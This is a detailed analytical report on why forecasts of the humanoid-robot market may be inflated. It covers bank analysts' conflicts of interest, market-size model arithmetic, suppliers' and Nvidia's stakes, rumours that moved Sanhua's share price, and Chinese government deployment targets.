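Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied 391 American companies that listed in 1990 and 1991. They compared "buy" recommendations from the banks that had sold the shares (the underwriters) with those from other brokers. In the first month that the rules let underwriters' analysts comment, those analysts issued about 50% more buy recommendations than others did. The shares they recommended then performed worse than those that other brokers recommended.

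This could happen without any pressure from bankers, because a company might hire the bank whose analyst already likes it best. A similar selection effect inflates the highest of many honest market forecasts.

In *The Relation Between Corporate Financing Activities, Analysts' Forecasts and Stock Returns*, Bradshaw, Richardson and Sloan (2006) measured how much cash American companies raised each year from shares and debt between 1971 and 2000, minus what they paid back. Analysts were more overoptimistic about companies that raised more, and those companies' shares later did worse. Banks' hopes of earning fees from these companies may explain part of this. Companies also tend to sell shares when the market overvalues them, and analysts can make the same mistake as the market. Either explanation is a reason for caution about forecasts for humanoid makers, which have been raising money at record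 speed.

Agrawal and Chen avoided the selection problem by measuring the pressure on analysts with the shares of revenue that 163 securities firms earned from investment banking and from brokerage. An analyst's opinion of one company can hardly change those shares, so the measure doesn't depend on who hired whom. They compared more than 170,000 forecasts of quarterly earnings per share and more than 38,000 forecasts of long-term earnings growth, usually over three to five years. About 3,000 analysts made these forecasts for some 7,400 American companies between January 1994 and March 2003.

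| Type of research | Link with investment banking | Link with brokerage commissions |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly earnings forecasts | No added bias or error | No added bias or error, but more frequent revisions |
| Long-term growth forecasts | No clear link | More optimistic |
| Stock recommendations | More positive | More positive |

The last row comes from a companion paper that Agrawal and Chen published in 2008. Quarterly forecasts showed no extra bias even for technology companies or during the late-1990s boom, when the pressure on analysts was probably strongest. Agrawal and Chen suggest that reputation explains the difference, because a wrong quarterly forecast embarrasses an analyst within three months, while few people remember a five-year growth forecast when it falls due.

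Dechow, Hutton and Sloan found in 2000 that underwriters' analysts were too optimistic about long-term growth at companies selling new shares, so banking fees may affect long-range forecasts in some settings. But Jacob, Rock and Weber found in 2008 that investment banks' short-term earnings forecasts were more accurate and less optimistic than those of independent research firms. Large banks can pay for better analysts, and that may outweigh the conflict of interest when a forecast will soon be checked against actual results.

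Trading records from 18 large American brokers for 2011 to 2015 suggest that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of optimism in earnings forecasts brought a broker about $19,000 a year in extra commissions for each analyst. The same improvement in accuracy brought about $27,000, but accuracy takes more work. Analysts whose optimism had brought in trades became more optimistic the next year, while those whose accuracy had brought in trades did not become more accurate. Analysts who generated little trading were also more likely to end up at a smaller or less prestigious broker. Commissions may therefore bias some earnings forecasts too, despite the reassuring result for quarterly forecasts.

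Professional investors allow for much of this bias. Agrawal and Chen found in 2008 that share prices reacted less to recommendations from analysts with larger conflicts of interest. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found in 2007 that institutions discounted underwriters' recommendations but small investors followed them. A journalist or official who quotes a bank's figure for the humanoid market is probably more like the small investor, with little reason to look up how the bank earns its money.

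### From five-year growth to 2050

If analysts are less careful with forecasts that nobody will check soon, their forecasts for 2035 or 2050 should worry us more than those for the next five years. An analyst who is 40 in 2026 will be 64 in 2050 and probably has little to fear from being wrong about that year.

The studies above concern the earnings and shares of particular companies, and no published study seems to have tested whether conflicts of interest also inflate banks' forecasts of market size decades ahead. The incentives differ, because a forecast for a whole market helps every robot maker and every bank that wants to underwrite one, so a bank that inflates its forecast gets only part of the benefit. Long-range reports also attract attention and trading, which gives banks a reason to publish striking numbers even about industries where they have no underwriting business to win.

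Researchers could run a first test before 2050 by comparing forecasts from banks with and without ties to humanoid makers to see which are higher, as Agrawal and Chen did for long-term growth forecasts. However, few banks have published humanoid forecasts, and those forecasts measure different things.

Morgan Stanley's and Deutsche Bank's long-range forecasts for humanoid robots differ far more than their near-term ones. In 2025 Morgan Stanley projected 302 million humanoids in China by 2050, about a third of the world's total, according to huabinoliver's *Over 700,000 companies compete in China’s robotics market*. That implies some 900 million worldwide. Deutsche Bank expects makers to ship 7 million in 2050. If each robot lasted ten years and makers had shipped that many in every one of the previous ten, 70 million would be in use, about one-thirteenth of the total Morgan Stanley's projection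 implies. The banks' June 2026 forecasts for Chinese shipments that year were 50,000 and about 40,000.

Morgan Stanley's forecasts for 2030 have also changed a lot. An early one put China's humanoid market that year at 12 billion yuan ($1.64 billion), according to Shenzhen Daily's *SZ robotics firm makes Morgan Stanley’s ‘Humanoid 100’ list*. A later one in 2025 put it at $3.4 billion, and by June 2026 the bank expected $15 billion, a ninefold increase if all three measured the same market. These revisions suggest that the 2050 forecast could be wrong by a very large factor, but because they were upward, they are no evidence that it is too high.

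### Inside a market-size model

A typical model for humanoids starts from human labour and works towards revenue:

yearly market = workers in scope × share of their work that robots can do × adoption rate × yearly revenue per robot

This version assumes one robot replaces one full-time worker. Yearly revenue per robot is its price divided by the years it lasts, plus any yearly fees for software and repairs. Suppose a forecaster chooses the inputs in the middle column below, but the right-hand column turns out to be correct.

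| Input | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in scope | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Share of their work that robots can do | 40% | 20% |
| Adoption rate | 50% | 25% |
| Yearly revenue per robot | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Yearly market | $2 trillion | $250 billion |

Three inputs are each double what they should be, so the result is eight times too high. No single input looks absurd. A forecaster could defend 40% and 50% by pointing to progress in AI, and nobody could prove either wrong today.

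Raising the same three inputs by only 26% each would double the estimated market. The share of work would go from 40% to about 50%, the adoption rate from 50% to 63%, and the revenue from $10,000 to $12,600. Someone who hoped for a larger total could choose each of these figures sincerely.

Errors do less damage if they are independent, because some of them cancel. If each of the three inputs is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3. An incentive to be optimistic pushes all the inputs the same way, so the errors no longer cancel.

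What a forecast's total measures matters as much as its inputs. In a 2024 analysis of the United States, Morgan Stanley projected 63 million working humanoids by 2050, affecting about $3 trillion of payroll, or about $48,000 of wages per robot. If each robot cost $50,000 and lasted ten years, makers would receive $5,000 a year in revenue per robot, or about $315 billion a year for all 63 million. Mistaking the payroll figure for the industry's revenue would then overstate revenue almost tenfold, even if the forecast were perfect.

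Price is the one input we can partly check now. In its early report, Morgan Stanley expected the average price of a humanoid to fall by 8% a year. Unitree's average price fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 in 2025, a drop of 72%, according to TMTPost's *订单排到2027年，谁在支撑人形机器人的“量产元年”？*. Part of this drop comes from a shift to smaller models. Morgan Stanley expected prices across the Chinese industry to fall another 15% in 2026, then rise slightly as customers moved to full-size robots.

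A faster fall in price reduces the revenue from each robot, but it may also persuade more customers to buy one. If halving the price doubles adoption, the market stays the same size. Knowing that one input was wrong is therefore not enough to tell whether the total is too high. The share of work that robots can do and the eventual adoption rate matter most for forecasting how much human labour robots will replace, and both will stay uncertain for much longer.

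### Which banks work for humanoid makers

Morgan Stanley publishes some of the most widely quoted humanoid forecasts and has reportedly been seeking business from AgiBot. In October 2025, Reuters named it as one of the banks on AgiBot's planned listing, and both companies declined to comment. The following July, Chan (2026) reported in *Chinese robot maker AgiBot targets a listing in Hong Kong’s booming market* that two people had named Citic Securities as a sponsor, and that one of them had also named Morgan Stanley and China International Capital Corporation.

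AgiBot has not published a prospectus, which would have to name the sponsors and so would confirm or refute the reports. If they are right, Morgan Stanley was working towards the listing of one of the world's two largest humanoid makers when it raised its forecasts in January and June 2026. AgiBot has since reportedly postponed the listing, which would also delay much of the banks' fee.

The ties between UBTech and its banks are better documented. The law firm Ashurst states that CLSA, Guotai Junan and TradeGo jointly placed HK$436 million of new UBTech shares with investors. CLSA belongs to Citic Securities, which also prepared Unitree for its listing in Shanghai. In February 2025 UBTech arranged to sell another 10.2 million shares, according to its filing *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2025). That November it announced a sale worth HK$3.1 billion (Dou, 2025, *Ubtech Robotics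 Plans to Raise Nearly USD400 Million in Hong Kong*). At an illustrative fee of 1%, the November sale would have earned its banks HK$31 million. A bank that wants to handle the next sale has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Deutsche Bank and the Japanese bank Nomura have no known comparable tie, although either may have one. Both published forecasts for 2026 close to Morgan Stanley's, so Morgan Stanley's reported work for AgiBot is not needed to explain its forecast.

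Under Rule 2241, a bank's American research reports must disclose whether the bank managed a public offering for the covered company in the past year, whether the company paid it for investment banking in that time, and whether it expects or intends to seek such pay in the next three months. Morgan Stanley's reports also carry a general notice that the firm does or seeks to do business with companies it covers, and that this may affect the objectivity of its research.

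These disclosures suit reports that rate a listed company's shares. A forecast for the whole Chinese market contains no rating of AgiBot, whose shares the public cannot yet buy. The rule also requires analysts to disclose other serious conflicts they know about. But the barriers that protect analysts from bankers may also keep analysts from knowing which listings the bankers are pursuing, and the rule lets banks withhold confidential information about future deals. A bank could therefore make every required disclosure without revealing that it hoped to underwrite a robot maker.

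Most people learn of the forecast from the news, which leaves out even the general notice. The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026) mentions that AgiBot was preparing to list but not that Morgan Stanley was reportedly one of its banks. The article is otherwise sceptical and warns that a forecast that doubles twice in six months could fall just as fast.

### When the banks' forecasts were too low

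Morgan Stanley entered 2026 expecting China to ship 14,000 humanoids that year. It doubled this forecast to 28,000 in January and raised it to 50,000 in June. Its estimate for 2025 was about 12,000, according to tech360.tv, so the original forecast implied growth of only 17%. Other forecasters were also raising theirs.

| Forecaster | What it covers | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, before January | China | 14,000 |
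| Morgan Stanley, January | China | 28,000 |
| Morgan Stanley, June | China | 50,000 |
| Deutsche Bank, 2025 | World | 17,500 |
| Deutsche Bank, June | World | Nearly 50,000, including about 40,000 in China |
| Nomura, mid-2026 | China | 40,000 to 50,000 |
| GGII, a Chinese research firm, mid-2026 | China | 62,500 |

The earlier forecasts were much too low. Counterpoint's global count had passed 38,000 by the end of September, and the total for the year will be about 54,000 if the fourth quarter only matches the third.

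That could support Morgan Stanley's forecast of 50,000, depending on what the bank means by Chinese shipments. If it counts all robots shipped by Chinese makers, and they kept the 97% share that Smart Analytics Global reported for the first half, the figure would be about 52,000. If it counts only robots bought in China, and Chinese customers took the 78% to 85% share that trackers reported, the figure would be 42,000 to 46,000.

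Low forecasts for the current year fit the pattern in the earnings studies, where conflicts added no clear bias to numbers that investors would soon check. Banks can also have reasons to start low. Companies like to beat analysts' quarterly forecasts, so an analyst who wants to please them may set a low one. Each upward revision also gives clients a new reason to trade. In June Morgan Stanley combined its higher robot forecast with an increase in its target price for shares of Leaderdrive, which makes precision gears for robots, from 269 to 464 yuan. The bank assumed that Leaderdrive would supply a key type of gear for 40% of the world's humanoids in 2026, so forecasting more robots raised the company's expected sales and the target price.

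A deliberately low initial forecast would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary mistake, but a mistake seems more likely here. Omdia also underestimated shipments, and Morgan Stanley's first revision followed new sales figures for 2025.

The evidence behind the June revision is stronger for demand than for useful work. Morgan Stanley cited a 6.8 billion yuan purchasing plan by State Grid, China's largest electricity network company, as a sign of commercial progress. Only 500 of the 8,500 robots in the plan were humanoids, and the rest were 3,000 two-armed robots and 5,000 four-legged ones. The bank expected about 70% of the year's humanoids to be half-size models, used mainly for entertainment, data collection, government projects and interactive services.

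Nomura expected industrial and commercial customers to take only 3% to 5% of Chinese shipments in 2026. If shipments total 50,000, that is at most 2,500 robots. Nomura assigned about 30% each to consumers and entertainment, 20% to government purchases and 15% to education. A bank could therefore forecast shipments correctly without testing its long-range model, which depends on robots replacing workers.

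Banks' own business also affects the shipments they forecast. Deutsche Bank attributed rising Chinese shipments to lower prices, aggressive selling and companies' plans to expand around the time of their stock-market listings. Banks help arrange those listings and can cite the resulting growth in their next reports. The robots may still go to real customers, but some of the growth could fade if regulators continue to slow listings.

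Short-range forecasts can also be far too high. In mid-2026, Nomura expected Tesla to ship 25,000 Optimus robots that year, give or take 10,000, and thought weekly production might reach about 1,000 in September. By October, Musk did not expect to deliver any of the robots to other companies until around the end of 2027.

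## Parts suppliers, chip makers and market-research firms

Nomura based its Optimus forecast on industry checks, according to TMTPost, and Morgan Stanley consulted parts suppliers for its June forecast. Suppliers know things outsiders don't, such as how many motors a customer has ordered for next month, but they also gain from optimism about robots, often sooner than the companies that build them.

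### How suppliers earn money before the robots work

A humanoid contains dozens of actuators (the motorised joints that move it), along with precision gears, screws, sensors and computers. A robot maker must buy these before it knows whether anyone wants the robot. It orders small batches for prototypes, then equipment for a production line, then parts for robots it will keep for research and training. Its suppliers earn money at every stage. If the robot maker fails, they lose a customer and perhaps some of the money it owes them, but they keep what they have already been paid.

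Sanhua Intelligent Controls, a Chinese company that mainly makes parts for air conditioners and electric cars, reportedly supplies actuators worth 28,000 to 30,000 yuan for each Tesla Optimus robot, though TMTPost attributes this figure only to market information. At that price, the 10,000 to 20,000 robots that Tesla plans to train in its own "Academy" would bring Sanhua 280 to 600 million yuan before any outside customer received one. That is only 1% to 2% of Sanhua's 2024 sales of about 28 billion yuan, and for now robots matter much more to its share price than to its profits.

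Analysts at the research firm Bernstein argued in June 2026 that robot makers have no lasting advantage over rivals, because a technical lead in China disappears after a year or two. They thought parts makers were better protected by the quality control and low costs those companies had developed in the car and electronics industries. The analysts may be right about who will profit if the market grows, but their argument is not evidence that it will grow.

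Suppliers can lose money on a high forecast if they build a production line for a million joints and sell 10,000. Car-parts makers risk less than most suppliers. 金融界's *马斯克加速Optimus量产* (2026) points out that making robot parts in volume takes much the same quality systems and automation as making car parts, so these companies could probably use some of an idle robot line for something else.

### What Nvidia earns from robots

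Nvidia sells the computers inside many robots and the data-centre chips that companies use to train them. It uses "physical AI" to mean AI that acts in the real world, including in cars and drones. On an earnings call in February 2026, it put its physical AI revenue at more than $6 billion for the year to January, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NVDA 4Q26 AI Summary*. That was about 3% of its total revenue of $215.9 billion (Nvidia, 2026). In May it put the figure at $9 billion for the latest twelve months, according to 第一财经's *营收暴涨106%，英伟达押注的物理AI正在显化* (2026). By August the figure was about $10 billion a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *AI: Physical AI w/ Nvidia's Long Game in Robots, Cars & More* (Parekh, 2026).

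The first increase is surprisingly large. For a twelve-month total to rise by nearly $3 billion in one quarter, the new quarter must exceed the one it replaces by that much, yet quarters in the year to January averaged only about $1.5 billion. Sales may have jumped, or Nvidia may have started counting more products as physical AI.

The computers inside humanoids can account for very little of Nvidia's physical AI revenue. Nvidia launched its most powerful robot computer, Jetson Thor, at $2,999 each for orders of at least 1,000. Counterpoint counted 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. If each had contained a Jetson Thor bought at that price, Nvidia would have received $114 million, about 1.5% of its physical AI revenue over nine months at the August rate. Many humanoids use cheaper chips, which would lower this figure, but the estimate also leaves out the data-centre chips that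 humanoid makers buy for training.

Nvidia doesn't report its revenue from robots separately. In late 2025, under the heading "Automotive and Robotics", it reported quarterly revenue of $592 million for cars but gave no figure for robots. In May 2026 it moved robotics into a broader category, Edge Computing, which it said also covers PCs, game consoles, workstations, cars and base stations for phone networks. Edge Computing brought in $8.2 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The category grew 42% in a year, but nobody outside Nvidia can tell how much of that growth came from robots.

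Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, expects the company's physical AI revenue to grow tenfold within a decade, to about $100 billion a year. He has also put the future market for humanoids and physical AI at $50 trillion, 500 times as much, according to Traderzeitung's *NVIDIA* (2026). In January 2025, Huang had used the same $50 trillion figure for the size of the manufacturing and logistics industries that physical AI would transform. If the later figure comes from there, it measures those industries' total sales, and they could spend only a small part of that on robots.

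Nvidia has also invested in robotics companies, including Figure, Skild AI and the German humanoid maker Neura Robotics. When these companies buy Nvidia's chips, some of its investment may return as revenue, a smaller version of the loop seen in data-centre investment. The amounts must be small compared with its total sales, but owning stakes in these companies gives Nvidia another reason to want high valuations for robot makers.

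Even so, Deepu Talla, who heads robotics at Nvidia, has been cautious about humanoids. He told reporters in Seoul in November 2026 that driverless cars and mobile warehouse robots had reached early commercial use. He said robots' "brains" still needed considerable research before they could handle very precise work with five fingers, according to iNews24's *엔비디아 부사장* (2026). His view deserves weight because humanoid makers are his customers. But his caution did Nvidia little harm, since the company also sells technology for cars and warehouse robots. In August it announced that Amazon's fleet of a million warehouse robots would adopt its robotics technology.

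### How a target comes back as evidence

Suppose a robot maker tells three suppliers of joints that it will build 100,000 robots a year. Each supplier hopes to win 60% of the business and announces enough capacity for 60,000 robots. An analyst adds up the announcements and finds capacity for 180,000. A reporter then writes that the supply chain is preparing for more robots than the maker promised. No customer has yet bought a robot, and all these numbers come from the maker's original target, so they add almost no evidence for it.

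Press coverage can make suppliers' capacity figures look like robot forecasts. In an article asking who was supporting the "first year of mass production", TMTPost lists suppliers' prospects next to banks' shipment forecasts. The gear maker Leaderdrive has orders booked into 2027, and another, Shuanghuan, plans capacity for 500,000 units in 2026. The article does not define a unit. It is probably a gearbox, and one humanoid needs several, but a hurried reader could mistake the figure for 500,000 robots, which would be ten times Morgan Stanley's forecast for China that year.

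The article also calls Sanhua the exclusive supplier of Optimus's rotary joints. But a representative of Tuopu, another Chinese car-parts maker, said the company had also worked with Tesla on rotary actuators, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Tesla Suppliers Pare Gains After Denying Knowledge of Optimus Factory Checks* (2026).

A target can also keep circulating after people in the industry have rejected it. *Sanhua's Tesla order rumor fuels China's robot frenzy, tests industrial reality*, by Chen and Yin, reports that in autumn 2025 executives called talk of Tesla producing 50,000 Optimus robots by 2026 unrealistic. Some investors were meanwhile speculating that a new Sanhua plant could make a million actuators a year, which Sanhua had not confirmed. An early Optimus had 28 actuators, and at that rate a million would be enough for about 36,000 robots, so the plant rumour seemed to support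 the Tesla rumour.

The figure of 50,000 appeared again on 18 September 2026, when 胡 reported that Tesla was inspecting its Chinese suppliers. She attributed the figure to other media and listed several earlier changes to Tesla's plans. Tesla announced the start of production at Fremont a month later.

### Sanhua's share price and two denials

On Wednesday 15 October 2025, online reports claimed that Tesla had ordered $685 million of linear actuators from Sanhua for Optimus. Sanhua's Hong Kong shares rose 13% that day and its Shenzhen shares rose 10%, the most the exchange allows, according to Lau, in *Sanhua denies massive Tesla order rumors after stock surges*. Sanhua then stated in a formal notice that the reports of a large robot order were untrue, that it had nothing important left to disclose and that it had given no interviews that day, according to FilingReader Intelligence's *Sanhua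 Intelligent Controls denies rumors of major robot order* (2025). On Thursday the Hong Kong shares fell 6.1%, leaving them about 6% above their price before the rumour.

A rough calculation would have raised doubts about the order. At TMTPost's price for Sanhua's actuators, $685 million would buy enough for about 170,000 robots. That same month, according to 胡, Tesla gave up its goal of 5,000 robots for 2025. Chen and Yin put the rumoured order at 50 billion yuan, or $7 billion, ten times the figure in Lau's report. They may have added a zero by mistake.

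The market's reaction was also large compared with the order. Five days later, Sanhua bought back some of its Shenzhen shares at about 46.6 yuan each, according to FilingReader Intelligence's *Sanhua Intelligent Controls announces share repurchase and capital adjustments* (2025). At that price, 10% of the value of its Shenzhen shares was about 17 billion yuan, more than three times the sales the order would have brought in, let alone the profit.

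The Shenzhen shares had already risen nearly 60% since early September. Chen and Yin report that Sanhua's second-largest shareholder sold 13.5 million shares at around that time. This shareholder had also issued bonds that investors could swap for its Sanhua shares, and the last swaps took place by 17 September, according to FilingReader Intelligence. The swaps averaged about 26 yuan a share. If the reported sales included some of these swaps, the shareholder profited much less from the excitement than the share price suggests. Nobody has produced evidence that the shareholder or Sanhua started the rumour.

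On 17 September 2026, a Chinese business newspaper reported that a Tesla team had arrived in Ningbo to inspect suppliers before mass production, and that Tesla had already placed orders. The next morning, shares in two suppliers, Tuopu and Sanhua, rose almost 7% and 4.3% respectively. Both companies said they knew of no new inspection, and Tuopu closed up 2.8% and Sanhua 1.9%. Joyson, a third supplier, declined to comment. Sanhua closed at 35.31 yuan, about a quarter below the price it had paid to buy back shares eleven months earlier.

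These denials were weaker than Sanhua's in 2025. They came from staff who answered when 胡 phoned Tuopu and other companies as an investor, and who may not have known about the inspections. Three days later, 金融界 cited an unnamed supply-chain source as saying that Tesla had inspected all three companies the previous week and that each already held Optimus orders of some size. It also cited a South China Morning Post report in which two executives with business ties to the suppliers said all three were part of the inspection.

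A formal notice deserves more trust than a phone call because the stock exchange can punish a company for publishing a false notice. But the exact wording matters. In October 2025, Sanhua denied having a large order, which does not rule out a small one.

### Market-research firms

Market-research firms sell the forecasts themselves, through data subscriptions, custom studies and reports that often cost several thousand dollars each. Their free summaries are partly advertisements, so they include a growth rate that journalists will quote but leave the method for paying customers. DIGITIMES, for example, published *Humanoid robots near mass production as suppliers face precision, ramp-up test* (Lin, 2026) with a free headline but kept the analysis behind a subscription, so non-subscribers could repeat the conclusion but not check it.

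Many buyers of market forecasts want large numbers. A startup needs a market size for its pitch to investors, and a parts maker needs one to justify a new plant. Companies that list in Hong Kong usually commission the industry section of their prospectus from a consultancy and disclose the fee. Consultancies also give forecasts away and make money advising companies on how to prepare for the predicted market. But firms that sell forecasts to the same clients every year have a reason to be careful, because clients who plan production around a forecast will notice if it is badly wrong. Agrawal and Chen measured which pressure is stronger for bank analysts, but no published study seems to have done so for market-research firms.

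A growth rate means little without the number it starts from. Published estimates of the 2025 humanoid market range from $0.6 billion to $5.6 billion. At 40% growth a year, the lowest would reach $3.2 billion by 2030 and the highest $30 billion. A firm that started from the lowest estimate would need to forecast growth of 119% a year to reach the same $30 billion. That rate would sound far more exciting in a press release than 40%, even though both forecasts give the same market size for 2030.

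Trade publications often pass on such material with little checking. The engineering site Electronic Specifier ran a forecast that transparent-display revenue would reach $100.2 million by 2032, though nobody can predict a market that precisely years ahead. Its next article, *AI hype is fuelling a bubble in humanoid robotics*, relied on deal counts from the research firm CB Insights and comments from Daiva Rakauskaitė, who manages a startup fund. She warned that humanoids could not yet prove their commercial value. She also praised the region where her fund invests, but her interest in promoting it did not lead her to inflate the humanoid market.

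Readers can often tell a count from an extrapolation even without the full report. A count covers a period that has ended and comes with a breakdown by company and a note on whether the figures are from filings, surveys or estimates. Outsiders can then compare it with what companies disclose, which is how Omdia's low figure for Unitree came to light. If a forecast grows by the same percentage every year, the firm has probably applied a growth rate to a starting figure without estimating how many factories will open or which customers will buy. Many reports combine a careful count of last year's sales with a forecast of this kind, and the count can make the forecast look more reliable than it is. Surveys can also mislead if the respondents are robot makers and suppliers repeating one another's targets.

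### Using suppliers' figures as a check

Suppliers' deliveries can be better evidence than anything a robot maker publishes, because a maker cannot build more robots than it has parts for:

robots built ≈ (parts delivered ÷ supplier's share of the orders − parts added to stock) ÷ parts per robot

Suppose a supplier with half of a maker's joint orders delivers 60,000 joints in a year. The maker has then received 120,000 joints. If 20,000 are still in its warehouse and each robot needs 20, it has built about 5,000 robots, and a claim of 12,000 would need explaining.

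Inventories and unpaid bills are also evidence of demand. If joints pile up at the supplier, or the robot maker takes longer to pay for them, demand is probably weaker than the maker has suggested. Faking these figures is hard because the two companies would have to invent deliveries and payments that auditors would accept.

Industry information also suggests a much smaller plan for Optimus than Tesla's public numbers do. According to TMTPost, Nomura reported in mid-2026 that Tesla had raised its target for yearly capacity at Fremont from 50,000 robots to about 70,000. Tesla's stated design capacity for the line is a million, about 14 times as many. Both figures can be right if Tesla wants to reach 70,000 soon and a million eventually, but a parts maker deciding how many machines to buy this year would use the smaller one.

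Even that kind of information failed to predict shipments, since Nomura also expected Tesla to ship about 25,000 robots in 2026. Suppliers can accurately report what a customer has told them to prepare for and still be wrong about what the customer will build. Parts delivered and paid for are much stronger evidence than a schedule.

Outsiders rarely have enough information to calculate a company's robot output from its suppliers' sales. Figure builds most of its robot itself, so its output is hard to estimate from its suppliers' accounts. Sanhua had not disclosed its actuator capacity or its robot customers when Chen and Yin wrote about it. Large parts makers also tend to report robot parts together with car parts, as Nvidia does with robots and game consoles. A small supplier that sells mainly to humanoid makers would be more useful, because its audited sales could set an upper limit on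 how many robots its customers had built.

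## Government targets and the officials who must meet them

In China, superiors often judge local officials by numbers the officials themselves report. Few outsiders can check an official's report that a city has met its robot target, although auditors do check the accounts of listed robot makers and their suppliers.

### How a national goal became local spending

In November 2023, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a guideline on humanoid robots. The ministry wanted the robots to "realise mass production by 2025", according to Dang in the South China Morning Post. The Chinese term, *piliang shengchan*, is closer to "batch production", and a few hundred robots might meet that target. The ministry also wanted two or three humanoid companies with global influence by 2025. By 2027, it wanted a secure supply chain and robots deeply integrated into the real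 economy, according to Xinhua (2023).

Neither report gives a number of robots, which makes it easy for officials to claim they met the goals. China reached the 2025 goals on almost any reading, since AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 humanoids that year. The 2027 goal is harder to meet because it concerns use, and factories and warehouses took only 18% of world shipments in the first half of 2026. But the goal's phrase "deeply integrated" has no agreed measure, so the ministry could declare success anyway.

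Others have since made the goal sound firmer. *Embodied AI*, a 2026 report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, mentions production targets of more than 10,000 humanoids by 2025 but doesn't say who set them. Ani Kelkar, a McKinsey partner, told O'Brien that China had issued a "mandate" to establish a humanoid ecosystem by 2025. A ministry guideline does not bind private companies as a mandate would, though local officials may well treat it as an instruction.

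Some cities acted before the ministry did. In June 2023 Beijing published a plan for its robot industry that included a humanoid innovation centre, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Reveals Plan to Boost Local Robot Industry* (2023). CGTN (2023) reported that the plan came with a 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) fund for robots of all kinds. 钛媒体 counted more than 40 policy documents on robots and their training issued by local governments between 2024 and June 2026. According to Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Unitree IPO a boost to robotics sector*, more than half of China's provinces and cities included the industry in their 2026 work reports, the annual speeches in which governments list what they intend to deliver.

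The plans came with subsidies and investment funds. Minhang, a district of Shanghai, covers up to 30% of robot companies' research spending on core parts, up to 30 million yuan, according to a February 2026 notice from its economic commission. It also covers up to 30% of their computing costs. MERICS reports that some local governments give discounts to buyers of humanoids. A national venture fund and three regional funds plan to invest 1 trillion yuan over 20 years in robotics and other emerging technologies. That averages 50 billion yuan a year across all those industries, so humanoid makers will receive far less than the full 1 trillion.

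Local governments are also customers, most visibly through data-collection centres. Hefei invested 59 million yuan in its centre, which works out to about 710,000 yuan for each of its 83 robots, including the building and equipment. RealMan planned a 500 million yuan project with an investment fund and a local state investor in Enyang, a district in Sichuan. 钛媒体 cites 218 public tenders for humanoids and similar robots in the first half of 2026, worth 1.72 billion yuan. That is nearly as much as China's humanoid tenders were worth in all of 2025, though the two totals may cover different robots.

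### The 2026 training campaign

In June 2026 the ministry set goals with numbers. It launched a "real-world training" campaign together with the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which oversees companies owned by the central government. Tian (2026), in *From dance to factory floor*, reported that local governments and state companies would have to test and deploy robots that year. The full notice, in MIIT's *工信部、国资委启动2026年度人形机器人与具身智能实景实训专项行动* (2026), lays out these steps:

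1. Ten provinces and large cities each choose at least 20 real workplaces, or "scenarios", and each participating state company chooses at least ten. They submit plans by 30 June.
2. For each scenario, the customer, a robot maker and their suppliers form a consortium and set technical goals.
3. The customer, or a third party it appoints, writes a test and reports the robot's success rate, safety and cost.
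4. Provinces and companies put robots that pass into similar workplaces.
5. Everyone reports results by 30 November. The two central bodies then assess them and favour strong performers in later policies and projects.

The national goals for the end of 2026 were to have more than 100 high-value scenarios and the ability to deploy robots on a scale of ten thousand. The first goal would be easy to meet, because the ten provinces' quotas alone add up to 200 scenarios.

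The second goal changed as others described it. The notice refers to a capability, which is close to what factories call capacity. Wei Kai, head of the AI institute at a state research academy, spoke of a ten-thousand-unit deployment "task" in Economic Information Daily's *两部门启动实景实训行动* (2026). About two weeks later, Tang wrote in a state newspaper article, *Training Initiative for Humanoid Robots, Embodied Intelligence* (2026), that China would push for "the commercial rollout of 10,000 humanoid robots".

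The goal may cover other robots besides humanoids. The campaign's official reporting form has a column for the total number of robots in each scenario, including humanoids on legs or wheels, four-legged robots and other types. In the State Grid purchasing plan that Morgan Stanley cited, only 500 of 8,500 robots were humanoids. With the same mix, 10,000 robots would include about 600 humanoids.

The form's sample entry is for ten robots. At that size, it would take 1,000 scenarios to reach 10,000 robots. If all of the roughly 100 companies that the commission oversees took part and everyone met the minimum quotas, there would be 1,200 scenarios and 12,000 robots. With 30 companies, there would be 500 scenarios and 5,000 robots.

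Economic Information Daily's article seems to contain another mistake, in its claim that Chinese makers shipped about 17,000 humanoids in 2025. According to the Hangzhou government's article, a report from CCID Media, which belongs to a state research centre, put Chinese shipments at 14,400, or 84.7% of the world total. Those figures imply a world total of about 17,000, which the newspaper may have mistaken for China's. This looks like an ordinary error, but it raised the Chinese figure by 18%.

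To limit padding, the ministry requires applicants to name a specific job and counts near-identical scenarios as one. Its sample job is plugging test connectors into electric-car batteries, with a success rate of at least 99% and no more than 15 seconds per attempt. Few humanoid makers have published results against a standard this clear.

Other rules also make inflated claims possible. A province may claim a scenario outside its borders if one of its own companies set it up, and the form doesn't explicitly bar the host province from listing it too. More importantly, a state company that must deploy robots may also write the test they have to pass. It can appoint a third party, but it doesn't have to. The form has a column for the number of robots but none for the hours they work.

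Wei expected the campaign to bring in orders quickly. Some shipments in late 2026 may therefore reflect quotas at state companies, and be little evidence of whether their managers would have bought the robots anyway. China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* describes the campaign as a "state-led scale-up mechanism", which seems right. But the campaign also requires tests of success rates and economic viability in real workplaces. If the ministry published all the results, including failures, they could be better evidence of useful work than any shipment count.

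### Why local officials overstate

Superiors decide whether to promote Chinese local officials, and they reward officials for meeting growth and investment targets. A mayor may move on after a few years, which is long enough to open a robot factory but often too short to learn whether anyone needs the robots. A mayor who waits for better evidence may leave office before the factory opens, and a successor would then get the credit.

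Officials also compete to outperform their counterparts in other cities. They tend to raise targets as they pass them down the hierarchy, which Chinese people call "adding weight at every level". If a province, a city and a district each add 20% to the target they receive, the district's target is 73% higher than the original. District officials then have to find enough robots, or other products they can count as robots, to meet it.

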